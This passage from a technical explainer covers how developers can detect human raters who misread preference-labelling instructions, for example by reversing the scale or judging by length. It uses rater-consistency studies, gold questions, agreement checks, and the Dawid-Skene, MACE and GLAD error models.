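A rater who mixed up the two jobs would sometimes still give the right label. If someone asks for help robbing a bank, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one, so a red-teamer who kept choosing the helpful reply would often be right by accident. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, which shows how often the two conflict. The damaging mistakes would be choosing the safer reply while red-teaming, or continuing to choose the worse reply after switching to the helpfulness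 job.

Anthropic did little to catch such mistakes. It chose workers mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and didn't filter them by the quality of their labels. Researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs and found that they agreed only about 63% of the time.

That number isn't enough to identify the cause. Suppose that workers who understood the task would have agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, as in OpenAI's 2020 project. Agreement would fall to 63% if 26% of the labels came from workers who had the instructions backwards, or if 52% came from workers who were guessing. It would also fall if the workers had different ideas from the researchers about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, and Anthropic had deliberately let them use their own.

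Most of the labels can't have been reversed, because a preference model trained on the data picked the right reply in 86% of cases on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A minority of workers could still have reversed their labels without anyone noticing.

An outside audit also leaves open whether raters reversed the labels. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations from the red-teaming data, each ending in the reply marked as less harmful. They classed 43.7% as harmful, 44.5% as unhelpful (nonsense, for example) and only 11.8% as acceptable. The 43.7% isn't necessarily the share of reversed labels, because a harmful reply is the correct choice when the alternative is worse. Chehbouni and colleagues assume that the alternatives were worse, but they classified only the preferred replies, so their results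 can't show how often the rejected one was safer. Testing for reversal would mean judging both replies in each pair, ideally with the results grouped by worker.

The audit found that workers had very different ideas of what counted as harmful. Some asked the assistant about violent crimes, while others asked what it would write in alphabet soup or whether time flows only forward. Some of these workers may have misunderstood the job, but the instructions didn't define harm, so it is hard to call their choices errors.

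### Conflicting ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues ran their check for conflicting scores on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The same person's scores for very similar items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%). An appendix reports a PRISM rate of 54.9% for a pool of nearly 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

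The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same prompt and reply from the same model:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
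| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the measurement artifacts to confusion about the task or inattention. These cases look more like lapses than misreadings. The person who gave 1 to the repeated words clearly recognized a failed reply that time, whereas someone with a fixed misunderstanding of the task would probably have given similar scores both times. The sample contained only contradictions, and the researchers used their own judgment to classify them, so 4 out of 44 does not mean that 9% of ratings were confused.

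PluriHarms compared people's scores for seven pairs of similar prompts. Three pairs made essentially the same request in different words, and the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful by the researchers' criteria, but people scored the less harmful prompt at least 15 points higher in 7.9% of comparisons. In a separate survey of 15 people, about 13% changed their scores by 15 points or more when only the wording changed.

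Like other repeat checks, most of these tests would miss a rater who always read the scale backwards, because reversing both scores doesn't change the size of the gap between them. Only the four pairs with an expected order could reveal the reversal, and only if the rater saw a large enough difference between the prompts. Even those pairs can miss a rater who applies the wrong criterion, since someone who took "harmful" to mean "offensive" would still put many of the pairs in the right order.

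Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. To find people who interpret a question differently but consistently, they recommend interviews and statistical checks for questions that work differently in different groups.

### What filtering inconsistent raters changed

The most striking result in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis used a different measure from the repeated items. The researchers had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they then calculated

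inconsistency = (variance of the person's scores within the theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of that person's scores).

A value near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. People below the median on this measure rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than people above it. To see the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. In the appendix, they report that the verdict differed from the full group's on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. They don't explain there how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

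This shows that the choice of raters can change the labels, but not that the filtered labels are better. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them may look inconsistent, while one who gives everything in the theme a 90 looks perfectly consistent. Reversing a person's scores doesn't change their variance, so a rater who inverted the scale would get the same inconsistency value as if they had used it correctly, and would be just as likely to pass the filter.

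### How common misreading might be

None of these studies measures the share of preference raters who misread their instructions, but the PluriHarms averages give a rough upper limit on how many raters reversed the harm scale. Two of the prompts asked harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and the 100 raters gave each an average harm score of 6.2. A rater who had the scale backwards would have scored them close to 100, so even if everyone else gave them 0, only about six raters could have made this mistake. The true number could easily be zero, and the limit doesn't cover raters who used the scale correctly but had the wrong idea of harm.

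Published preference data can't provide a general estimate of how often raters misread tasks, partly because developers remove some workers. Scale AI dropped freelancers who did badly on test items in OpenAI's 2019 project, and Anthropic banned a few workers for very poor data. Some of them may have misread the task, but the published labels can't show how many. Finding out whether the remaining workers misread it would require asking them what they thought the task was.

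Even a reliable estimate of the percentage of raters who misread a task wouldn't give the percentage of bad labels, because some raters produce far more labels than others. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data, an average of 4% each, so one prolific worker who misread the instructions could have affected thousands of comparisons.

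## Test questions and agreement checks

Developers can catch many misreaders by asking test questions and counting the right answers. An attention check shows only whether a rater is reading. A comprehension check asks about the instructions, such as whether accuracy or length matters more. A gold question looks like normal work, but the developer knows the right answer.

| Rater | Attention check | Comprehension check | Gold question |
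|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | Often fails | Often fails | Right about half the time |
| Inverted | Passes | Fails only if it covers the scale | Usually wrong |
| Wrong-criterion | Passes | Fails if it covers the misread rule | Depends on the pair |
| Adversarial | Passes | Passes | Wrong whenever the rater chooses |

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used attention checks when they hired eight people to label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. They removed one person who missed one of three checks, because the pass mark was 80%. They also removed a person who passed the checks but whose agreement with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively averaged only 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score alone can't show whether this person misread the instructions, guessed or held unusual views.

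Workers also get used to common attention checks. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, did reasonably well on familiar checks, but most failed a rarer kind.

*HireWatch* (2026), a study of AI and employment law, used both attention and comprehension checks. People had to pick 25 interview questions from a list of 200 items. Two of the items were attention checks, worded as instructions to select them even though they were not interview questions. One group also had to identify which areas an internal memo told them to evaluate, and 120 of 150 people (80%) answered correctly. In *Social validation of post-treatment outcomes of adults who stutter*, only 31 of 1,141 people failed the attention and comprehension checks. Failure rates depend so much on the questions that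 they are weak evidence of how common misreading is.

A rater who skimmed the memo would fail the comprehension question without having misunderstood anything. A rater who passes may still have misread the memo, for example by remembering that accuracy comes first but assuming that a longer reply is more accurate because it contains more facts. Having raters apply the rule to an example is a better test.

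Some checks detect only certain kinds of misreading. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI replies, asked raters which of two replies placed the advertisement earlier. This question would catch a rater who mixes up replies A and B, but not one who misunderstands what makes an advertisement acceptable.

### Writing questions that expose a misreading

A gold question can detect a suspected misreading of the instructions if that misreading and the correct reading lead to opposite answers. The developer therefore has to guess in advance how raters might misread the instructions.

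| Suspected misreading | Pair of replies | Right choice | Misreader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scale runs the other way | A true reply and a false one of similar length | True | False |
| Longer is better | A short accurate reply and a long false one | Short | Long |
| Refuse anything that sounds violent | Instructions for killing a Python process and a refusal | Instructions | Refusal |
| Rounding is a serious error | A clear reply with a rounded figure and a muddled one with the exact figure | Clear | Muddled |

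One kind of pair is rarely enough. Given a short accurate reply and a long false one, an inverted rater will choose the long one, just like a rater who judges by length. Adding pairs in which the accurate reply is longer separates them. If careful raters are right 85% of the time on such questions, their average scores would be:

| Rater | Accurate reply is shorter (10 pairs) | Accurate reply is longer (10 pairs) | Total |
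|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17 |
| Inverted | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Judges by length | 1.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Guesser | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A developer who looked only at the total would mistake the rater who judges by length for a guesser. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, by Ipeirotis, describes a similar case. A company's chief executive sorted websites into four grades, from suitable for everyone to pornographic. The executive put 80% of the sites that belonged in the first, mildest grade into the second, and all of those that belonged in the second into the third. With the example's mix of sites, only 27% of the executive's labels were right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But whenever the executive chose the second grade, the site belonged in the first. Developers should record which wrong answers a rater gives, as well as how many.

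The right answer should also appear equally often in each position. Ipeirotis points out that if 85% of sites belong in the mildest grade, a worker who puts every site there is wrong only 15% of the time and scores better than a good worker who is wrong 20% of the time. Similarly, a rater who always clicks left would do well on gold questions whose right answer is usually on the left. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, reports research in which evenly distributed gold questions worked best.

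Developers can also reverse the question, asking a rater which reply is better on one occasion and which is worse on another. A rater who names the same reply both times either ignored the wording or always clicks the same side. But unless the developer knows the right answer, this check will miss raters who consistently report the opposite of what they mean and raters who think longer replies are better, because both will name a different reply each time.

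Careful people also make mistakes on reversed questions, as the survey evidence on reversed scales suggests. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), three people judged whether each image matched a set of statements. All three agreed on 88.3% of affirmative statements but only 70.2% of negated ones, so a developer who relies heavily on negative wording may flag people who understand the task.

Writing many gold questions by hand is slow. With programmatic gold, the developer starts from a reply known to be right and uses software to insert a known type of error into a copy. For example, the software could change a date and add three paragraphs of filler, which gives a short accurate reply and a long false one. The developer knows what is wrong with each copy, so a rater's failures point to the rule they missed. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites research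 in which this method supplied more gold without raising costs. Someone still has to read the results, because an automatic edit may not introduce an error.

### What 20 gold questions can show

Suppose every rater answers 20 gold questions, and the developer flags anyone with 5 or fewer right. If a rater has probability p of answering each question correctly, the chance of being flagged is

P(5 or fewer right) = Σ C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 0 to 5,

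where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. For an inverted rater who is right 15% of the time, the chance is 93%. For a guesser it is 2.1%, and for a sound rater who is right 85% of the time it is practically zero.

These figures look excellent, but guessers may be much more common than inverted raters. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 people with 300 guessers, 5 inverted raters and 695 sound ones, the choice of threshold matters a lot:

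| Flag raters with | Inverted raters flagged | Guessers flagged | Share of flagged raters who are inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer right | 3.2 | 0.4 | 89% |
| 4 or fewer right | 4.1 | 1.8 | 70% |
| 5 or fewer right | 4.7 | 6.2 | 43% |
| 6 or fewer right | 4.9 | 17.3 | 22% |

With a threshold of 5, more than half the flagged raters are guessers. Reversing all the flagged raters' labels would be a mistake, though it would do little extra harm because the guessers' labels would still be random. The exact score helps distinguish guessers from inverted raters. In this pool, a rater with 2 right answers has a 95% chance of being inverted, while one with 5 is about nine times as likely to be a guesser as to be inverted.

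A second test of 20 questions solves most of the problem, and only about 11 people need to take it. Of the inverted raters among them, 93% will fail again, compared with 2.1% of the guessers. About 97% of those who fail both tests will be inverted.

The same calculation works for a rater who judges by length, if the accurate reply is shorter in half the pairs and longer in the other half. The developer flags anyone who chose the longer reply in at least 15 of 20 pairs. A rater who chooses the longer reply 85% of the time has a 93% chance of being flagged, compared with 2.1% for a guesser and about 0.25% for a sound rater.

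Collecting 20 gold answers from each rater can take a while. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of online comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, inserted gold questions at a rate of 2% and paused raters who fell below the required standard. At that rate, a rater would label 1,000 items before answering 20 gold questions. Misreaders make the same mistakes from the start, so it is better to put most of the gold early. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* also cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. A rater with 400 labels would need 20, and the average MultiPref rater, with about 184 labels, would need 14. Flagging raters who get 3 or fewer of the 14 right would catch 85% of the inverted raters in this example and flag 2.9% of guessers.

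### Gold for matters of taste

These calculations assume that careful raters usually agree with the gold answer. If only 70% of them do, an inverted rater will be right 30% of the time, and the threshold of 5 will catch 42% of inverted raters instead of 93%. Careful raters will also score worse. Developers can ask several experts to settle the answers, but this is expensive, and experts often disagree too, as they did in MultiPref.

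Test questions that use only clear-cut pairs have more reliable answers but miss some misreadings. A rater who is too strict about small errors will still do well on pairs where one reply is plainly awful. To catch this rater, the developer needs a borderline pair that the instructions explicitly settle, such as one where a reply rounds a number and the instructions say that ordinary rounding doesn't count as an error.

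Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend test questions that have certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They select these questions by taking the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's choices matched the recorded labels for more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs.

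Choosing test questions by a reward model's confidence may be a poor way to find misreaders. The model is likely to be most confident when one reply is more accurate, more detailed and more polite than the other, and a rater who judges by any one of those qualities will pass. If the model was trained on labels from raters who misread the instructions, it may also be confident in wrong answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts filter the questions. Those experts could keep only the pairs on which a suspected misreading gives the wrong answer.

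One study tested its gold questions on 90 people recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each person chose the safer reply in nine pairs, two of which were tests, and received a bonus for getting both tests right. Half the participants saw real gold questions, while the other half saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which reply to select.

| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven pairs after passing | After failing | Gap |
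|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real gold separated the better raters from the worse ones slightly more sharply, but the gap was only about 4 points wider. One answer out of seven changes a person's accuracy by 14 points, so the experiment is weak evidence. It also provides little evidence about misreading, because even the people who failed were right on more than 80% of the other pairs, while a group of inverted raters would have scored well below half.

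The added instructions could also confuse raters who had understood the task. The researchers chose at random which reply raters should select, and in one printed example it is the reply that explains how to use social media to hurt an ex. To pass that check, a rater had to choose the more harmful reply in a task that asked for the safer one.

Real gold questions can become recognizable too. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* warns that small sets repeat, and workers flag the repeated questions. A guesser who recognizes gold questions can read them carefully and click through everything else. Unless other workers share the correct answers, an honest misreader gains less from recognizing them, because they still believe the wrong answer is right.

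### Comparing raters with one another

Without test questions that have known answers, a developer can treat the other raters' majority label as the right answer. *NegT2IBench* did this by scoring each person's labels against those of the other two people on the same image, then averaging the scores to measure human agreement. To find misreaders, the developer would keep each person's score separate and look for anyone who agrees with the others less often than expected by chance.

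In the earlier panel of five raters, the majority of A, B and C is right 89.6% of the time. E, who is right 20% of the time, agrees with that majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.2 × 0.896 + 0.8 × 0.104 = 26%.

D, who guesses, agrees with it 50% of the time, and another sound rater would agree 74% of the time. With 50 shared items, flagging anyone who agrees on 17 or fewer would catch about 92% of raters like E and flag 1.6% of guessers. This works about as well as 20 gold questions, but 50 shared items take a long time to collect when overlap is low.

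Chance agreement can be higher than 50%. MultiPref's labels favor reply B by 1.78 to 1, so B wins about 64% of the time. Two raters who each chose B that often without reading anything would agree on 54% of pairs.

An agreement score barely below chance is also weak evidence of systematic confusion. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) reports agreement of −0.003, where 0 is chance, on one category of climate disinformation, and attributes it to annotators systematically confusing a topic with a claim about it. They may well have done so, but the score is too close to 0 to show it.

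The below-chance test fails when most raters share the misreading. In a large pool of equally skilled raters like A and E, two people who read the scale the same way agree 68% of the time, and two who read it opposite ways agree 32% of the time. If a share m of the pool is inverted, an inverted rater's average agreement with the others is

0.68m + 0.32(1 − m).

When 10% of raters apply the instructions in reverse, they agree with other raters 36% of the time on average, so they stand out. When 30% do, their agreement rate is 43%, and the developer needs more shared items to detect them. When 70% do, their rate rises to 57% while the other raters' rate falls to 43%, so the check flags the raters who understood the task.

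An independent expert can check whether the majority is wrong. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and the expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them. If the expert understood the task, most of the crowd can't have understood it backwards.

A rater's agreement with other people can also reveal more than consistency with their own earlier answers. In *Deja Vu*, Williams, Goh and colleagues had about 400 workers count flowers in pictures of dried plants or the Greek letter tau in pictures of ancient manuscripts. One of each worker's ten pictures appeared twice. Workers whose counts were close to the group's median were more accurate on both tasks. Those who repeated their own counts were more accurate with flowers but not with taus.

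A developer can also compare a rater's choice with their written reason. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of preferences about privacy, used an AI judge to decide which reply each explanation argued for and whether the rater had chosen that reply. A rater whose reasons keep favoring the other reply has probably reversed the buttons. A rater who applies the wrong criterion would pass this check, but their reasons might reveal the criterion. Collecting reasons takes time, so *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked for one with every choice during training and with only 28% of annotations afterward.

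### Why measures of effort miss misreaders

Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams treat a rater's quality as a matter of effort. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *How Humans Help LLMs*, a rater judges each pair carefully with probability η and flips a coin otherwise. A careful answer is like a random draw from the views of the whole population. The chance that the rater agrees with an expert is then

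P(agree) = (1 + c̄η)/2,

where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), p is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first reply and p_e is the chance that the expert does.

If both chances are 70% on every pair, c̄ is 0.16, and a fully careful rater would agree with the expert 58% of the time, only slightly more often than a guesser. If both chances are 95%, c̄ is 0.81, and the careful rater would agree 90.5% of the time. The number of checks needed for a given precision grows with 1/c̄², so the 70% pairs require about 26 times as many checks as the 95% pairs.

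Real preference data contain many close calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated that on three of four datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels to distinguish fully careful raters from less careful ones with reasonable reliability. They therefore propose asking raters to judge some pairs twice. Under their model,

P(same answer) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ is the chance that a rater answers the repeat at random despite being careful. They prove that the typical error in estimating η can't shrink faster than 1/(c̄√n) with n expert checks or 1/((1 − δ)√n) with n repeats. Repeats have the better limit when 1 − δ is larger than c̄, as they expect for preference data.

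This model can't represent an inverted rater, who is careful but reports every choice backwards. Such a rater agrees with the expert at a rate of (1 − c̄)/2, which would require η = −1. The model only allows values from 0 to 1, so the closest fit is 0, the same as for someone flipping a coin. When shown the same pairs again, the inverted rater repeats their own answers as often as a fully careful rater who reads the instructions correctly, and so gets η = 1. The developer might fire this rater after an expert check, or pay them a bonus after a repeat check.

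A negative c̄ could also represent an inverted rater. Liu, Wang and colleagues allow for this case but say that a rater is unlikely in practice to disagree with the expert on most items. Their test also needs c̄ in advance, so the developer would already have to know that the rater's answers were inverted. A rater who applies the wrong criterion usually looks lazy when compared with the expert but diligent when checked on repeated items.

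Both papers also study how to pay raters who adjust their effort to the test. If a rater gets a bonus for passing, they can save effort by aiming just above the pass mark, so extra checks help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. With n checks, the developer's loss from not seeing effort directly is proportional to 1/√(n log n) under an all-or-nothing bonus, or 1/n if pay rises steadily with the score. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.3 with the bonus and 4 with steadily rising pay. As noted earlier, though, a bonus does little by itself to correct a misreading.

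The golden-questions paper offers a second model of effort, which multiplies the difference between two replies' Bradley-Terry scores by θ, a number from 0 to 1:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ(r_A − r_B)).

When A scores one point more than B, a fully careful rater (θ = 1) chooses A 73% of the time, as before. This falls to 62% at θ = 0.5 and 50% at θ = 0. A θ of −1 would give 27%, the rate for an inverted rater of the same skill, but Liu, Cai and colleagues don't let θ go below zero.

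## Estimating each rater's errors when the right answers are unknown

Models of effort can't represent an inverted rater because their scale stops at zero, but an older model from medicine can. Doctors may record different answers about the same patient, and often nobody can check who is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the answers alone. Researchers later applied the model to crowdworkers. With it, a developer can detect a rater who usually gives the wrong answer, even without gold questions.

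The Dawid-Skene model estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together, since each can be used to estimate the other. It starts from a rough guess at the answers, uses that guess to estimate how often each rater makes mistakes, then uses those error rates to work out the most likely answers, and repeats.

### The model and its assumptions

For a pair of replies, let the right answer be 1 if the left reply is better and 0 if the right reply is better. The model makes four assumptions:

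- Every item has one right answer.
- Each rater has a fixed confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each response for each right answer.
- Difficulty doesn't matter. A rater is equally likely to err on all items with the same right answer.
- Raters err independently. Among items with the same right answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Let p_t be the share of items whose right answer is t, y_ij the response of rater j to item i, and C_j(t, k) the chance that rater j responds k when the right answer is t. The probability of all the recorded responses is

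L = Π_i Σ_t p_t Π_j C_j(t, y_ij).

For each item, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the raters' responses if the right answer is 1. It does the same for 0, then adds the two results, weighting each by how common that answer is. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, gives the same formula.

The best estimates are the shares and matrices that make L as large as possible. Dawid and Skene found them with expectation-maximization (EM), which they call a "slow but sure" method. It repeats two steps. The expectation step holds the matrices fixed and calculates the probability that the right answer to item i is t:

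μ_i(t) = p_t Π_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_s p_s Π_j C_j(s, y_ij).

The maximization step holds those probabilities fixed and recalculates the matrices:

C_j(t, k) = (sum of μ_i(t) over the items where rater j responded k) / (sum of μ_i(t) over all of rater j's items).

It also resets p_t to the average of μ_i(t). Each round raises L or leaves it unchanged, and the developer stops when the estimates settle.

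### One item from the five-rater panel

In the earlier panel, A, B and C are right 80% of the time, D guesses, and E is right 20% of the time because E reads the scale backwards. Suppose A and B answer 1 for an item and C, D and E answer 0, so the majority answer is 0.

If the developer already knows the error rates, and the two answers are equally common overall, the expectation step looks like this:

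| Rater | Response | Chance of it if the answer is 1 | Chance of it if the answer is 0 | Effect on the odds of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 80% | 20% | Multiplied by 4 |
| B | 1 | 80% | 20% | Multiplied by 4 |
| C | 0 | 20% | 80% | Divided by 4 |
| D | 0 | 50% | 50% | None |
| E | 0 | 80% | 20% | Multiplied by 4 |

The odds that the right answer is 1 start at 1 to 1 and end at 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or 94%. E's vote for 0 is evidence for 1, and D's vote makes no difference.

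The model's estimate of the right answer also depends on how common each answer is. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two of three raters choose the first category but the model gives it a probability of only 11%. Part of the reason is that just 20% of items belong in that category. If half did, the same votes would give it a probability of 34%.

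To see how the maximization step works, suppose that E judged four items:

| Item | Responses of A, B and C | E's response | Probability that the answer is 1 | Probability that it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| Second | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| Third | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.941 |
| Fourth | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.941 | 0.059 |

The probabilities of 1 add up to 2.937. The two items where E responded 0 supply 1.937 of that total, so the new estimate is that E responds 0 to 66% of items whose answer is 1. The same calculation with the last column gives the other row of the matrix:

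| Right answer | E responds 1 | E responds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 66% |
| 0 | 94% | 6% |

Four items are far too few for a reliable estimate, but E already looks inverted. Passonneau and Carpenter add a small fraction to every count, which keeps a rater with few items from getting a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

### Starting without any error rates

In practice the developer doesn't know the error rates at the start. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, begin with the votes. If two of five raters respond 1, the first guess is that the answer is 1 with probability 40%. With a very large number of items, the estimated accuracy of the five raters would change as follows:

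| | A, B and C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one update | 64% | 60% | 49% |
| After two | 70% | 57% | 37% |
| After three | 76% | 54% | 27% |
| Eventually | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The first update overestimates the accuracy of D and E, because each rater's own vote makes up a fifth of the answer that the update compares it with. It underestimates A, B and C, because the first guess gives D's and E's votes as much weight as theirs. D seems almost as accurate as A, and E seems to be guessing. But A, B and C agree with one another more often than they agree with D or E, so the next round gives their votes more weight. E's estimated accuracy, already just under 50%, then drops to 37%, and E's votes become increasingly strong evidence against the answers E chose.

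*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes a package for the programming language R that fits this model, so developers don't need to write the procedure themselves. One example uses anaesthetists' ratings of patients. Users can also specify in advance which mistakes they expect to be common.

### Accurate raters and informative raters

E is the least accurate rater on the panel, but E's answers are as useful as A's once the developer knows to reverse them. *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang, 2010) distinguishes this kind of bias, which the developer can undo, from error, which the developer can't. For example, a rater who always grades websites one grade too harshly is biased, while a rater who picks grades at random makes errors, because random grades contain no information to recover.

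Their method replaces each response with the probabilities of the possible right answers, given that rater's matrix. When E responds 0, the replacement is an 80% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 0. It then scores the rater by how uncertain these replacements are. If there are two possible answers and all mistakes count equally, the score is 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability of 1. A and E both score 0.32, D scores 0.5, and a perfect or perfectly inverted rater scores 0. Developers can also weight mistakes differently, for example if approving a dangerous reply is worse than rejecting a safe one.

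Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, use a simpler score that doesn't depend on how common each answer is. For two answers it is

S = (α + β − 1)²,

where α is the chance that the rater is right when the answer is 1, and β is the chance when the answer is 0. A "spammer", in their sense, has a score near zero. The table assumes that the left reply is better in half the pairs:

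| Rater | α (left reply is better) | β (right reply is better) | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Perfectly inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.36 |
| E | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.36 |
| D | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

Squaring removes the sign, so the score shows whether a rater's answers are useful but not whether they are backwards. A developer looking for misreaders needs the unsquared value, α + β − 1, which is +0.6 for A and −0.6 for E.

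The table also shows why the matrix is more useful than accuracy when some raters habitually click on one side. D and the rater who always clicks left are both right half the time, but the always-left rater's matrix has "left, 100%" in both rows. An inverted rater's rows differ because that rater's choice depends on which reply is better.

This works only if the developer randomizes the order of the replies and records it. Otherwise, a rater who always clicks left may look perfect, or no different from one choosing at random.

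A rater who applies the wrong criterion is harder to recognize. If the longer reply is more accurate in 60% of pairs, someone who always picks the longer one has an α and a β of 60% each and a score of only 0.04. The matrix groups this rater's responses by the right answer, not by length, so it doesn't show that the rater is choosing by length.

Raykar and Yu tested the score on simulated data in which ten good raters, ten guessers and ten raters who reversed their answers labeled 500 items. The score ranked the guessers last, below the reversed raters, whereas ranking by accuracy placed the reversed raters low.

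They also found what looks like a real inverted rater. In a project where 39 people each labeled 108 pictures as one of two kinds of blue bird, annotator 21 ranked last by accuracy. The estimated matrix showed that this person could tell the birds apart but swapped their names, and the new score moved them to the middle of the ranking. The labels don't show why, but learning the two names backwards would produce this result.

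A single fixed matrix can misrepresent a rater who changes strategy partway through. In a set of news articles labeled for sentiment, annotator 7 ranked low on the score. The researchers who supplied the data described this person as "quirky", having argued at length about what the question meant and apparently changed strategy at least once. A rater who reads the scale backwards for half the job and correctly for the other half has a matrix like a guesser's, although each half would be informative by itself.

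*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) uses a related model that can't represent inversion. On each item, a rater either gives the right answer, with probability θ, or answers without regard to it. With two possible answers, α + β − 1 equals θ, which can't be negative. The model can accurately describe a rater who always clicks left, but the closest it can get to an inverted rater is θ = 0.

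On three real datasets, MACE's trust scores correlated at 0.90 or higher with workers' true accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other workers. Its tests of bad raters used simulated annotators that answered at random or always chose the same label. MACE is therefore good for removing guessers, but it would discard the work of a rater who consistently reverses the labels.

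### Adding the difficulty of each item

The Dawid-Skene model treats a close call and an obvious choice alike. GLAD, the model that Whitehill and colleagues proposed, gives every item its own difficulty. The chance that rater i labels item j correctly is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_i β_j)),

where α_i is now the rater's ability and β_j is larger for easier items. A guesser has an ability of 0. The paper explains negative ability as either malice or "a consistent misunderstanding".

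Under this model, inverted raters are wrong most often on easy items. A rater with an ability of −1 is right on only 5% of easy items (β = 3) but on 45% of hard ones (β = 0.2). A rater who is merely unskilled, with an ability of +0.2, is right on 65% of the easy items and 51% of the hard ones. A developer who suspects that a rater has the scale backwards should therefore check the clearest pairs first.

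GLAD uses only one number for each rater, so it can't distinguish someone who always clicks left from someone who chooses at random. Both would have an ability near zero.

Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 people labeling 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper reports 25 good labelers for every bad one, but with that mix a majority of 50 people would almost never be wrong. The error rate for majority vote fits 25 bad labelers for every good one, so the printed ratio is probably reversed.

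The simulation with reversed labels started from 3,572 real labels that Mechanical Turk workers had given to 160 photographs of smiles, saying whether each smile showed real enjoyment. Two certified experts had supplied the right answers. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photographs, and majority vote matched them on 72%. The researchers then added as many as 750 artificial labels that tended to be the opposite of the experts' answers. The accuracy of majority vote fell steeply, while GLAD's fell much less because it assigned the artificial labelers negative abilities and reversed their votes.

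At most about 17% of the labels in that test were artificial, and the artificial labelers inverted the right answer. The test therefore provides little evidence about people who misread only part of the instructions.

### Applying the model to preference votes

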